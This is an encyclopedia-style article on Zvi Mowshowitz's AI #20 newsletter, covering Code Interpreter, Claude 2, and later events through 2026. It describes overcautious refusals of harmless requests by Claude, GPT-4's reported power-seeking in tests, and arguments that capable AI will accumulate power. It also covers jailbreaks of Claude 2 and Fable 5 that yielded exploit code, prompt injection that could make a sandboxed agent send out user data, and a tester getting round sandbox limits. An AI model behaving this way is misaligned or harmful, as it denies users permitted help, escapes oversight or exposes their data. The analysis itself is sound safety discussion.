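# Claude 2 and ChatGPT's Code Interpreter in Mid-July 2023, as Covered in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI #20

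## The newsletter and the state of chatbots in early July 2023

The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence. He published issue AI #20, titled "Code Interpreter and Claude 2.0 for Everyone", on 13 July 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just given its paying users Code Interpreter, a mode in which the chatbot writes and runs its own programs. Its rival Anthropic had just released a new model, Claude 2. The issue covers both products, along with jobs, fake voices, regulation and the possibility that AI will kill everyone.

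### Mowshowitz and his weekly posts

Mowshowitz has a mathematics degree from Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He won a Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001 and entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. He later worked as a trader and ran a medical research company, MetaMed, which closed in 2015.

Mowshowitz told the podcast host Nathan Labenz how he came to write about AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. His interest began with a debate between the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that an AI might suddenly improve itself to far beyond human level. For more than a decade he left the problem to others because he thought his math was too weak for the theoretical work it then seemed to need. In 2020 he began writing about COVID, mostly to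 sort out his own thinking. When the pandemic wound down, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace the weekly COVID posts, and his readers told him they wanted that. By July 2023 he was writing more than 10,000 words a week.

Mowshowitz wanted a reader who had ignored AI since the last issue to be able to catch up in one place. He collected links from Twitter lists and blog feeds, sorted them into standing sections, and wrote the commentary himself. The posts are therefore a very good record of what people were arguing about in a given week, but a less reliable record of fact. On the introductory page of his blog, Don’t Worry About the Vase, he warns that he works too fast to check everything fully and that there will be errors. The series had reached *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement* by February 2026.

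### Mundane utility and extinction risk

Each post starts with what Mowshowitz calls mundane utility, the everyday usefulness of existing AI systems, and later turns to the dangers of much more capable ones. He keeps the two apart because he reaches opposite verdicts on them. He told Labenz that present language models are "almost entirely positive", and he thought nearly all the fears about their misuse were exaggerated. But he expected AI that surpasses human intelligence to lead almost by default to the death of every human, or at least to the loss of human control over the future, unless people took great care.

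The argument is roughly that people will give capable AI systems goals, and many of those goals will contain the word "most," as in "make the most money" or "make the most people happy." Money, computers and influence help with nearly every such goal, so a system that pursues one hard will try to gather them. If it gathers them better than people can, it will end up holding them. Mowshowitz said nobody yet knows how to control what such a system pursues, or which goals would be safe to give it even with that control.

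When pressed for a number, he put the chance of doom at 50%. He thought the exact number mattered little, because very few actions make sense at 10% that would not make sense at 90%. He guessed that in about half of the futures where humanity loses, the builders fail to make AI do what they intend. In the other half they succeed, but their instructions or the resulting competition among AI systems ruin things anyway.

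In AI #20, Mowshowitz answers an objection from Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress. Crawford grants that an AI could reason its way to seeking power, but he thinks this would take "extreme" optimization, which he considers strange and easy to avoid, since a system that understands return on investment will not take over the world to deliver a coffee. Mowshowitz replies that extreme optimization appears whenever it is rewarded and works better than relaxed optimization, and that he knows this from his years as a professional player. On his account, the coffee robot leaves the world alone because a takeover would not currently help it deliver the coffee, and that would change if the robot were more capable.

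They also disagreed about evidence. Crawford discounted the power-seeking behavior that testers had seen in GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, because it had failed. Mowshowitz answers that by this standard only a successful grab for power would ever count. This seems right as far as it goes, but he then concedes that his side has not yet made the strongest or most formal case for power-seeking. That is a real concession, because in mid-2023 the case rested mostly on general reasoning about optimizers and comparisons with human competition, with little experimental evidence from actual models.

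The difference between the two verdicts also influenced his views on AI policy. He told Labenz he feared that a frightened public would demand action and get limits on harmless, productive uses of AI, but no controls on training the most advanced models.

### The chatbots on offer

The strongest chatbot in early July 2023 was ChatGPT running GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A subscription cost $20 a month, according to Tiferes' *AI Future Newsletter*, and non-subscribers got the weaker GPT-3.5. Subscribers could send GPT-4 only 25 messages every three hours. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #21*, the following week's issue, that OpenAI was about to double the limit and that he had never hit it. GPT-4's knowledge ended in 2021, and OpenAI had just taken its web browsing feature offline.

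Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was harder to access. Anthropic sold access to selected businesses, and most other people who tried the model used it through Slack or Poe, an app from the question-and-answer company Quora. Microsoft's Bing offered a free chatbot built on GPT-4 that could search the web. Google had Bard, which Mowshowitz thought failed at the core task no matter how many features Google added. Inflection AI had Pi, and in AI #20 he asks what Pi is supposed to be good for.

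Mowshowitz paid for GPT-4 and also used Bing and Claude, mainly for questions that were hard to put to a search engine and for coding, where he said his productivity went "through the roof". He didn't use them for his writing because he found them very bad at summarizing the things he writes about. He once asked Claude for ten more things that, like democracy, are the worst option except for all the others, and got five really good ones before the quality dropped.

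### How the models work, and how people test them

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train a large neural network by having it predict the next token over and over across an enormous body of text, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. The finished model writes an answer the same way: it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. An early mistake therefore stays in the text. Mowshowitz gives an example in AI #21, where he asked Claude 2 whether Alabama has a higher GDP per person than Japan (it does). The first word of the answer was wrong, and the rest was an attempt to explain the mistake away.

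The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anything outside it, such as the start of a very long conversation, has no effect on the answer. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a window of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, the figure given in *A huge ChatGPT competitor emerges* (Cheung, 2023). Willison (2023), a software developer and daily blogger, uploaded a 34,000-token file to a model with a window of that size and got a workable summary.

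After this training alone, a model continues text, and it may answer a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a usable chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. Mowshowitz complains in AI #21 that feedback of the form "is A or B better" warps the training because it leaves out how bad a mistake is. Doctors learn to accept more small errors in order to avoid a large one, and a model can't learn this from feedback that only marks answers right or wrong. He also thinks that even a much improved RLHF would almost certainly not be enough to ensure the safety of an AI as capable as a human researcher.

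Developers use the same kind of training to make a model refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks in 2023 were long scripts that anybody could paste in. Others were conversational tricks, such as stating a wrong answer and letting the model correct it.

Red teaming is the deliberate search for failures of this sort, by developers or people they hire, preferably before release. Mowshowitz wanted more of it to resemble speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. In AI #21 he quotes the designer Andy Matuschak, who observed that speedrunners had built better debugging tools than the games' developers had.

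ARC Evals, an outside group now called METR, tested whether a model could replicate and survive on its own, which would mean getting money, renting a server and setting up a copy of itself there. These tests help indicate how much damage a model could do once someone has jailbroken it, whereas a jailbreak shows that the model will produce what it should refuse. A model can be easy to jailbreak and still be fairly harmless because it can't do much damage.

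### The events in order

- **5 July 2023.** OpenAI announces its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledges a fifth of the computing power it has secured to date to a four-year effort to keep AI far smarter than humans under control. Leike later explained, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints in AI #21, that the team would not build an AI researcher, only work out how to make one trustworthy by the time it arrived.
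- **6 July.** OpenAI begins to roll out Code Interpreter to ChatGPT's paying users. On 10 July Willison was still calling it "newly released".
- **11 July.** Anthropic releases Claude 2. Labenz's podcast puts out *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* the same day.
- **13 July.** Mowshowitz publishes AI #20. The Washington Post is first to report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI.
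- **20 July.** Mowshowitz publishes AI #21.

Mowshowitz does not mention the FTC investigation in AI #20, which came out the day the news broke. He discusses it in AI #21.

### What AI #20 contains

The issue has about twenty sections, and most of their titles recur from week to week. Code Interpreter comes first, followed by "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", its counterpart "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", and sections on faked voices, prompts and jobs. Claude 2 has its own section about a third of the way down. Mowshowitz then covers new companies, economic speculation, regulation, podcasts and what would improve his opinion of the major AI companies. The last third is mostly about how to argue about extinction risk and who is or isn't worried about it.

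Early in the newsletter, a neuroscience researcher reports large gains from AI in coding and data analysis, and Mowshowitz comments that the worse you are at coding, the more you gain. An editor at Gizmodo got ten minutes' warning before the site published an AI-written chronology of Star Wars films that had the order wrong. For phone scams that use a copied voice, Mowshowitz advises people to let the police handle it. He points out that kidnappers and fraudsters rely on victims who tell nobody, so a general habit of calling the police would make real kidnappings less profitable too.

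Claude 2 and Code Interpreter take up well under a quarter of Mowshowitz's commentary. He gives the most room to economics, regulation and people who are not worried. One long passage discusses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model, society learns over time whether the technology is dangerous, and a disaster does harm in the sectors that have adopted it, so it makes sense to adopt slowly and in some sectors first. Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but rejects the assumptions. He argues that extinction risk depends on how advanced the underlying technology is, not on who uses it, so keeping AI out of a few industries would give up some of the benefit without reducing the risk.

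He is friendlier to a Google DeepMind paper on international institutions for AI. It proposes bodies for four jobs: building expert consensus, setting and enforcing safety standards, spreading access to the technology, and conducting joint safety research. Mowshowitz likes the first and the last. He doubts that poor countries need a special institution to get AI when they could use phones, internet access or money. In his view, the standards body has the highest stakes, but the paper's discussion of it avoids the hardest question, which is whether some systems are too dangerous for anyone to train, whatever checks they pass.

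Near the end he dismisses a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which "superforecasters", people with strong prediction records, gave low odds of extinction from AI. He says they spent very little time on the question and had little incentive to get it right, since nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. He got some support the following week. In AI #21 he quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who noted that the superforecasters' median estimate for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, when a leak had already put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried participants, also said he had met little serious engagement. But another participant told Mowshowitz that the discussion had been serious and had failed to change anyone's mind. If so, the forecasters gave low odds because they had heard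 the case for extinction risk and found it weak, not because they had made too little effort.

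## Code Interpreter reaches ChatGPT's paying users

OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter as an experimental feature in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a post of 23 March, and selected testers used it through the spring. In July, OpenAI made it an option in the settings for all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, about two million people according to Latent Space's essay and podcast episode *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*.

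### How the tool works

Code Interpreter writes and runs programs itself and receives any error messages directly. With an ordinary chatbot, the user has to run the program and paste any error message back into the chat.

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks which region grew fastest. The model writes a few lines of Python that open the file and print the first rows. OpenAI's servers run those lines in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. The printed rows go back to the model as text, so it has the column names and can write the code that compares the regions. If a line fails, Python's error message goes back too, and the model writes a corrected version. Willison, who had been using the tool almost every day as a tester, told Latent Space that he had seen it try four or five times before it got to the right solution. The user gets a written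 answer, often with a chart or a file to download.

The sandbox keeps its files and variables between steps, so later code can build on earlier code. A file on its disk takes up no room in the model's context window until the code prints some of it. This is why Willison advised uploading long texts instead of pasting them into the chat.

At launch, users could upload files of up to 100 megabytes. Willison had a 150-megabyte file, so he compressed it and the model unzipped it. The sandbox came with more than 330 Python libraries for tasks such as statistics, maps and reading text in images. A session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit. When it timed out, the user lost the uploaded files but the conversation stayed on the screen, and the model sometimes kept writing code for files that no longer existed. The podcast's advice was to open a new chat when this happened.

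The sandbox also had no internet access, because OpenAI wanted to keep AI-written code from having unintended effects in the outside world. OpenAI admitted that this made the tool less useful, but considered it "the right initial tradeoff". Testers tried to get around the other limits. Willison uploaded Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, and was able to use it in the sandbox until OpenAI stopped it. He asked what harm he could do inside a container with no network and little disk space, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would break out.

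Without network access, the code couldn't call a language model either. One of the podcast's hosts wanted to add facts he was sure GPT-4 knew to a table of superheroes. In this mode, the model kept trying to write code when it only had to fill in the blanks, so plain GPT-4 was better for that task.

### What running code fixes, and what it doesn't

A language model predicts the digits of a long multiplication the way it predicts any other text, and it often gets some wrong. With Python available, it only has to write the multiplication as code, and the computer does the arithmetic. Counting the words in a paragraph works the same way.

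Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, makes this case in *What AI can do with a toolbox... Getting started with Code Interpreter*, a guide on his blog One Useful Thing. He had tested the tool for a couple of months and called it the most useful and interesting mode of AI he had used. He gave it a public list of superheroes and their powers with almost no instructions. It cleaned and merged the data, noticed that some columns had the wrong names, and built a statistical model to predict a hero's powers from other traits. Mollick wrote that the tool did in seconds things he had taken weeks to master in his PhD, with fewer errors than he would expect from a human analyst. Willison called it the most exciting tool in AI and compared it to a coding intern who is really smart and really stupid, and who never gets frustrated and gives up.

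Mollick thought that code kept the model "honest", since Python produces an error if the code is incorrect, and since the code handles the data, the model can't insert figures of its own. This is only partly right, because Python doesn't detect a poor choice of method if the code runs. In his own example, some of the heroes had missing numbers, and the model filled the gaps with the average of the other heroes. Mollick would have dropped those entries. Filling in averages causes no error in Python, but it makes data look more uniform than they are and can hide real relationships.

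A reader on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also posts his newsletter, had a worse experience using the tool on a puzzle from D&D.Sci, a series in which players look for the hidden rules behind an invented fantasy dataset. Each row recorded a battle between a green team and a blue team, and which one won. The player knows which team the enemy will field and has to choose a team that beats it. The tool collected every game in which the enemy team had played, but miscounted the winners.

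Four invented games are enough to show the mistake. Call the enemy team X and the others A, B, C and D.

| Game | Green team | Blue team | Winner | Team that beat X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | A | Blue | A |
| 2 | B | X | Green | B |
| 3 | X | C | Green | none |
| 4 | D | X | Blue | none |

To find the teams that beat X, you have to check which color X played in each game and keep the games that the other color won. Those are games 1 and 2, so the answer is A and B. The tool's code didn't account for which side X was on. It kept every game that blue won and listed the blue teams as the winners. In this example, blue won games 1 and 4, so the code lists A and X, omitting B and wrongly including X itself. In the real puzzle, the tool went on to suggest copying the enemy's team because this seemed "to work quite well".

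More data would not have fixed the faulty count, and Python would not have produced an error message. If X plays each color equally often and wins the same share of its games with either, blue wins half of all the games, and X is the blue team in a share of those wins equal to its own win rate. An enemy that wins 80% of its games would therefore make up 80% of the list of teams that beat it. The stronger the enemy, the more often it would appear on the list as a team to copy.

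### Should amateurs analyze data?

Mowshowitz opens AI #20 with the many reports that Code Interpreter was "scary good", then spends most of the section on people who thought it would do harm. Some complained that it would flood the internet with false findings. The investor Josh Wolfe had posted a correlation between the decline of union membership and the long fall in interest rates, and critics saw it as an example of what was coming. Mowshowitz points out that Wolfe called the correlation spurious, but later in the thread, where few people would see it. He agrees that people with new statistical tools will spread "a whole bunch of dumb stuff" for a while. He thinks that they can't learn statistics any other way, and that GPT-4 explains very well why such a correlation proves nothing, if anyone asks.

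Russ Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, had noticed subtler errors that a user could easily miss. Mowshowitz implies in reply that Microsoft Excel has the same problem. He says everyone knows that a person has to check a language model's output, and that other outputs need checking too.

The data scientist Teresa Kubacka objected, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the tool relies on data having the expected form. It recovers from the kinds of errors that were common in its training data, but it will probably fail if someone corrupts a file in an unnatural way, even when a person could see the problem at a glance.

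Mowshowitz accepts this but denies that it makes the tool worse than useless for people with little skill in data analysis. He argues that most people's problem is that they do almost no data analysis, because it is annoying. He compares the critics to an expert who refuses to give an estimate because the answer might be 30% or 50%, when the person asking only wants to know whether it is closer to 1%, 50% or 99%. A fallible answer that is easy to get is better than none, as long as the user knows how large its errors can be.

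That condition is hard to meet. The comparison works for errors that leave the answer roughly right, and many of the tool's errors were probably like that. But its D&D.Sci answer wrongly pointed the player to the enemy's own team, and a beginner who couldn't read the code would have had no reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest where the user can check the result another way, or where little depends on it.

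Dave Friedman raised a related problem, which Mowshowitz takes up in *AI #21*. Friedman says that data scientists help people see what is in their data and also keep executives from jumping to conclusions about it. Code Interpreter does the first job but removes the person who did the second. Ideally, Mowshowitz says, everybody would learn enough to know when to consult a real data scientist. Failing that, he thinks people should check before they act, unless the data are simple or they can verify the conclusion themselves. He calls the tool a godsend for people with basic statistical literacy, including himself, but says he hasn't yet had a use for it. His argument therefore rested on other people's reports and general reasoning, while Mollick, Willison and the LessWrong reader had all tried the tool.

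The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to the interface because users could not edit the code in place. Mowshowitz thought this a better objection, because anyone who wanted to go deeper would often have to start over, and the tool would lose the expert users who do the most careful work. He also wondered whether people would be better off if they could see and modify the code. A reader corrected him with two shared chats. Clicking "Show work" displays the code, and another click copies it. The reader had changed a program in an outside editor and asked the model to run the new version, and the model added a line the reader had forgotten and ran it. So users could see all the code in the chat but had to edit it elsewhere. That is an inconvenience for experts, and seeing the code is little help to beginners who can't read it.

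### Tests of the tool

Two groups of researchers published controlled tests in August 2023. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, Zhou and colleagues tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best earlier result with GPT-4 was 53.9%. With Code Interpreter, the model solved 69.7%, and its accuracy rose with the number of times it was allowed to run code. When the researchers told it to check each answer with more code and try again if the check failed, it solved 73.5%. When they also sampled several solutions and chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to solutions that had passed the check, it solved 84.3%.

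Computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson wrote 105 new high-school and college-level problems in science and mathematics. They tested GPT-4 on the problems with Code Interpreter and, separately, with a plugin for Wolfram Alpha, a calculation engine. Both tools helped significantly. The most common failures were what they called interface failures, in which GPT-4 could not phrase the problem in a way that got a useful answer from the tool.

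Newer models have long since passed these scores, but the two results still fit the July argument quite well. A competition problem has one correct answer, and a program can often test a candidate by substituting it into the equation. Most questions about a spreadsheet have no such test, and the hard part is turning the question into the right calculation, which is where Davis and Aaronson saw GPT-4 fail.

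Later researchers tested that skill on business data. In *DABstep*, Egg, Iglesias Goyanes, Kingma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 450 tasks from a financial analytics platform. Many require an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps) to combine several files with written rules about what the numbers mean. The best agent they tried solved only 14.55% of the hardest tasks. Within months, Nam and colleagues at Google raised this to about 45% with DS-STAR, an agent that checks after each step whether the plan so far is enough to answer the question. This check is meant to catch a poorly chosen analysis, which Python's error messages can't detect.

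### From Code Interpreter to ChatGPT Work

Mollick had complained that the name was terrible, since the tool might be most useful to people who don't code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that by 28 August 2023 the company was calling it Advanced Data Analysis. In May 2024 OpenAI added expandable, interactive tables and charts. Around the end of that year it let users run Python in "canvas", an editing pane beside the conversation, which answered Narayanan's objection.

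In March 2025, Willison still called Code Interpreter his favorite coding agent, although it had received very few upgrades in two years (*32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*). The larger changes came in early 2026, when he found that the sandbox could install software packages and download files. He had been heartbroken in 2023 when OpenAI stopped him from adding his own packages.

Anthropic released its equivalent, called "Upgraded file creation and analysis", in September 2025. Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, found it very similar to OpenAI's, though with a smaller file limit (30 megabytes against 512). The important difference was that Claude's sandbox could reach a short list of internet sites, including GitHub, where programmers share code. Anthropic warned that this "may put your data at risk", because an attacker could hide instructions in a file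 or on a web page, and Claude might follow them and send out the user's private data. Anthropic advised users to watch Claude at work and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Willison felt that this unfairly left the problem to users, though he wasn't sure what more the company could do. ChatGPT's sandbox was closed to the internet, so an attacker using the same method would have had no direct way to get data out.

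OpenAI gave up that protection in its next product, ChatGPT Work, which it introduced on 9 July 2026. Work is an agent that takes on longer jobs and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Willison noticed that the sandbox could reach the internet when he switched the mobile app from Chat to Work. At the end of August he described Work as "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful".

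In AI #20, Mowshowitz predicted that somebody would eventually build an interface that worked better than the existing one for most purposes. He was right, although it took longer than the excitement of July 2023 suggested. Mollick's guide to choosing an AI was still all about chat in mid-2025, and by July 2026 it mostly recommended agents that do hours of work from one request. But people still tell ChatGPT Work what they want by typing a message, and in October 2026 OpenAI added calculators, diagrams and other interactive elements to ordinary chat answers.

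## Anthropic releases Claude 2

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, five days after OpenAI began giving its subscribers Code Interpreter. Until then, most people could reach Claude only through Slack or Poe. With the release, anyone in the US or UK could use it for free at claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which was still in public testing. Businesses paid the same price for Claude 2 as for Claude 1.3.

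Claude 2 had a context window of 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic had trained it to handle 200,000. Its knowledge ran to about early 2023, while GPT-4's stopped in 2021. Claude 2 couldn't browse the web.

### How good was it?

The table compares the scores in Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the post announcing the release, with GPT-4's. HumanEval measures whether short Python functions written by a model pass tests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) gives GPT-4's scores on these two benchmarks and on the bar exam. The GRE comparison comes from TIME, which covered the release a week later.

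| Test | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 56.0% | 71.2% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.2% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 73.0% | 76.5% | 75.7% |
| GRE verbal, percentile | – | 95th | 99th |
| GRE quantitative, percentile | – | 42nd | 80th |
| GRE writing, percentile | – | 91st | 54th |

Claude 2 also scored between 63% and 69% on each of the three steps of the US medical licensing exam, where about 60% is a pass. Anthropic had removed the images from the questions and transcribed the tables.

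Mowshowitz guessed in AI #20 that Claude 2 was "between 0.1 and 0.2 GPTs" better than Claude 1.3, where one GPT is presumably a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He based this on the model card because he hadn't tried the model yet. He also wrote that Claude 2's coding had improved a lot but was still behind GPT-4's.

The published scores don't support Mowshowitz on coding, since Claude 2 scored four points higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval. That lead is only about seven of the test's 164 problems, though, and GPT-4's 67.0% came from OpenAI's original report on the model. Researchers later got higher scores from a newer version. The two models were probably about equal at writing short functions. Mowshowitz may still have been right about longer programming work, which HumanEval doesn't test, but he gave no evidence for it.

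His overall verdict holds up better. TIME also found that the gains were marginal outside coding. Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei told the magazine that Claude 2 fit the scaling laws, the equations that predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. Ethan Mollick thought GPT-4 was perhaps slightly ahead overall. The GRE results are hard to compare because Anthropic gave Claude 2 sample questions and told it to reason step by step, while GPT-4 had no samples. Lennart Heim, who studies AI governance, pointed out that a small gain can matter a great deal if it makes a product reliable enough to use. For example, a self-driving car that is right 98% of the time is useless but might become useful at 99.9%.

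The early users whose reports Mowshowitz collected in *AI #21* were more enthusiastic. Many found Claude 2 much better than GPT-4 at sounding human and at being creative and funny. The tests in the table don't measure these qualities, so a verdict based on the model card would miss them. But these were impressions from people who try a new model in its first week, and nobody had run a blind comparison. Claude 2 and GPT-4 both failed Mowshowitz's own question about Alabama and Japan, which Bard answered correctly.

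### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained Claude 2 partly with human feedback and constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes its own answers using written principles. TIME illustrates the method with a user who wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi network.

1. The unrefined model gets the request and explains how to do it.
2. The developers prompt the model to criticize its answer. It points out that the hacking would be illegal and unethical.
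3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism, and now it declines to help.
4. The developers repeat this with a large number of requests and train the model to give answers like the rewritten ones.
5. In a further stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices take the place of human choices in the kind of training used for RLHF.

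The principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, draw on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources. One is to choose the answer "least intended to build a relationship with the user", and another is to choose the answer that is less existentially risky for the human race.

Mowshowitz suspected that the details of how Anthropic did this explained much of Claude's habit of refusing harmless requests. He called this a much bigger topic and didn't argue the point. One possible explanation is that a refusal is almost never more harmful than the alternative answer, so a model trained to make its answers less harmful will learn to refuse too much unless its training also rewards being useful. Anthropic used human feedback to reward usefulness, and Amodei told TIME that the company made several versions of Claude 2 and chose the one that best met its needs. The number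 of refusals therefore depended partly on how Anthropic chose to balance harmlessness and usefulness.

The suspicion is also somewhat at odds with user reports a week later. According to *AI #21*, early users thought Claude 2 was less likely than GPT-4 to cripple its answers in the name of harmlessness.

### The safety tests in the model card

Anthropic describes model cards as a way to share a model's purpose, limits, training data and performance, and it has promised one with every future release. In the card for Claude 2, Anthropic used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to report how often people preferred Claude 2's answers to Claude 1.3's. If one model is rated d points above another, people should prefer it in 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons.

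| Quality | Elo change from Claude 1.3 | How often people would prefer Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +46 | about 57% |
| Honesty | +35 | about 55% |
| Harmlessness | −4 | about 49% |

Mowshowitz worried about relying too much on Elo but thought it was good enough for this broad comparison. It probably was for the first two rows, but the drop in harmlessness is too small to mean much. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a later Anthropic study, raters chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. With 500 comparisons for each pair of models, a gap of 22 points was only just statistically significant. Distinguishing a gap of 4 points from no gap would take roughly 29,000 comparisons.

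Anthropic nevertheless announced that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. That claim came from a different test, in which an automated system scored the model's answers to a large set of harmful prompts. The two results are compatible. If, hypothetically, Claude 1.3 gave harmful answers to 4% of the prompts and Claude 2 to 2%, Claude 2 would be twice as good by this measure, but a person comparing the models would notice the difference in only a few cases in a hundred.

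The raters may also have been judging evasiveness. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic compared a standard constitutional model with models trained to favor whatever is good for humanity. The latter were less harmful when researchers scored each answer from 0 to 4, but they had no similar lead in harmlessness Elo. Anthropic had told the raters in that study to mark down evasive answers, even when both answers were harmless. If the raters of Claude 2 had similar instructions, a model that avoided harm by dodging more questions would have gained nothing in Elo.

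Mowshowitz objected mainly to the automated scoring. The system flagged a handful of answers as harmful, but people who read them found that three were fine. He asked whether anybody had read the other 324. A grader that wrongly flags harmless answers may also miss harmful ones, and he wrote that trusting such a grader without systematic spot checks is "exactly the kind of hole that gets you killed".

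A spot check would have helped, but it could have missed several harmful answers. If people had read 100 of the 324 answers, chosen at random, and found nothing harmful, they could have been 95% confident only that no more than about eight of the 324 were harmful. A sample of that size would miss all eight about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that there wasn't even one, they would have had to read 308 answers, and at that point they might as well have read them all, which would take perhaps a day.

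Anthropic said in its announcement that it regularly checked the automated results by hand. It didn't say how many answers it checked or whether they included ones the system had passed, so the statement only partly answers Mowshowitz.

Claude 2 was also slightly less prone to stereotypes than its predecessor. Anthropic had written examples of unbiased answers by hand and trained the model on them. But Claude 2 did worse on questions that could be answered from the passage provided, and Anthropic guessed that it was refusing to answer some of them. Mowshowitz wanted someone to force it to answer and see whether it had become less accurate or just more reluctant, though he considered needless refusal a fault too.

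Most of these tests concerned everyday harms. ARC Evals tested whether Claude 2 could replicate on its own and did not detect that ability. A negative result like this depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the ability, but this was the only test in the card that directly addressed whether Claude 2 could become very dangerous if it were misused or misbehaved.

### The jailbreaks, and Mowshowitz's argument from them

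Users had jailbroken Claude 2 by the time AI #20 came out, two days after the release. Michael Trazzi had tried and failed, but when he asked how hard it was, two people told him they had succeeded. The method was simple enough to make Anthropic look foolish for missing it. Mowshowitz defended the company, arguing that people try simple tricks first and that the public sees the one that worked but not the many Anthropic had blocked.

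Anthropic had said that no model was immune to jailbreaks, and Mowshowitz thought it unreasonable to demand that Claude 2 be the first. In his view, the ARC Evals result made the release acceptable because a jailbroken Claude 2 couldn't do enough damage, not because anyone expected to prevent jailbreaks.

This defense works only for weak models. If a jailbroken model could do catastrophic damage, its developer would have to prevent every jailbreak, which Mowshowitz had just called impossible. He thinks it is still worth fixing jailbreaks as developers learn of them, but he doesn't think this can make a dangerous model safe, because there will always be another jailbreak.

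The argument depends heavily on the word "every". If a single failure could kill everyone, he is right. But many dangers aren't like that, and imperfect protection against them can be worth a lot. A criminal who wants help with hacking does much less harm if a jailbreak takes weeks to find, works for only one task and gets the account closed than if anyone can paste it in from a website.

### What happened when the models became dangerous

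By June 2026, Anthropic could no longer defend a release by arguing that the model was too weak to matter. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In the system card, the much longer successor to the model card, Anthropic (2026) also judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, and on 9 June it released the same model to the public with added safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

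The most important safeguard, which Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is a set of classifiers. These smaller AI systems watch the user's requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks like a dangerous cybersecurity task. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic had already put classifiers against chemical and biological misuse on its other recent frontier models. For Fable 5, it deliberately set the new ones to block many requests that were probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, so a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only material that is probably harmless.

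Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that internal and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The system card concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

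Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the cause was a jailbreak, and it later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

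Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day.

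Much of this went as Mowshowitz had argued it would. Anthropic now says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It responded to Amazon's report by fixing one more jailbreak. The company also still relies on the reasoning used to excuse Claude 2. It has proposed that the industry rate each jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. Amazon's discovery would rate very low on the first measure because it hardly took users beyond existing tools.

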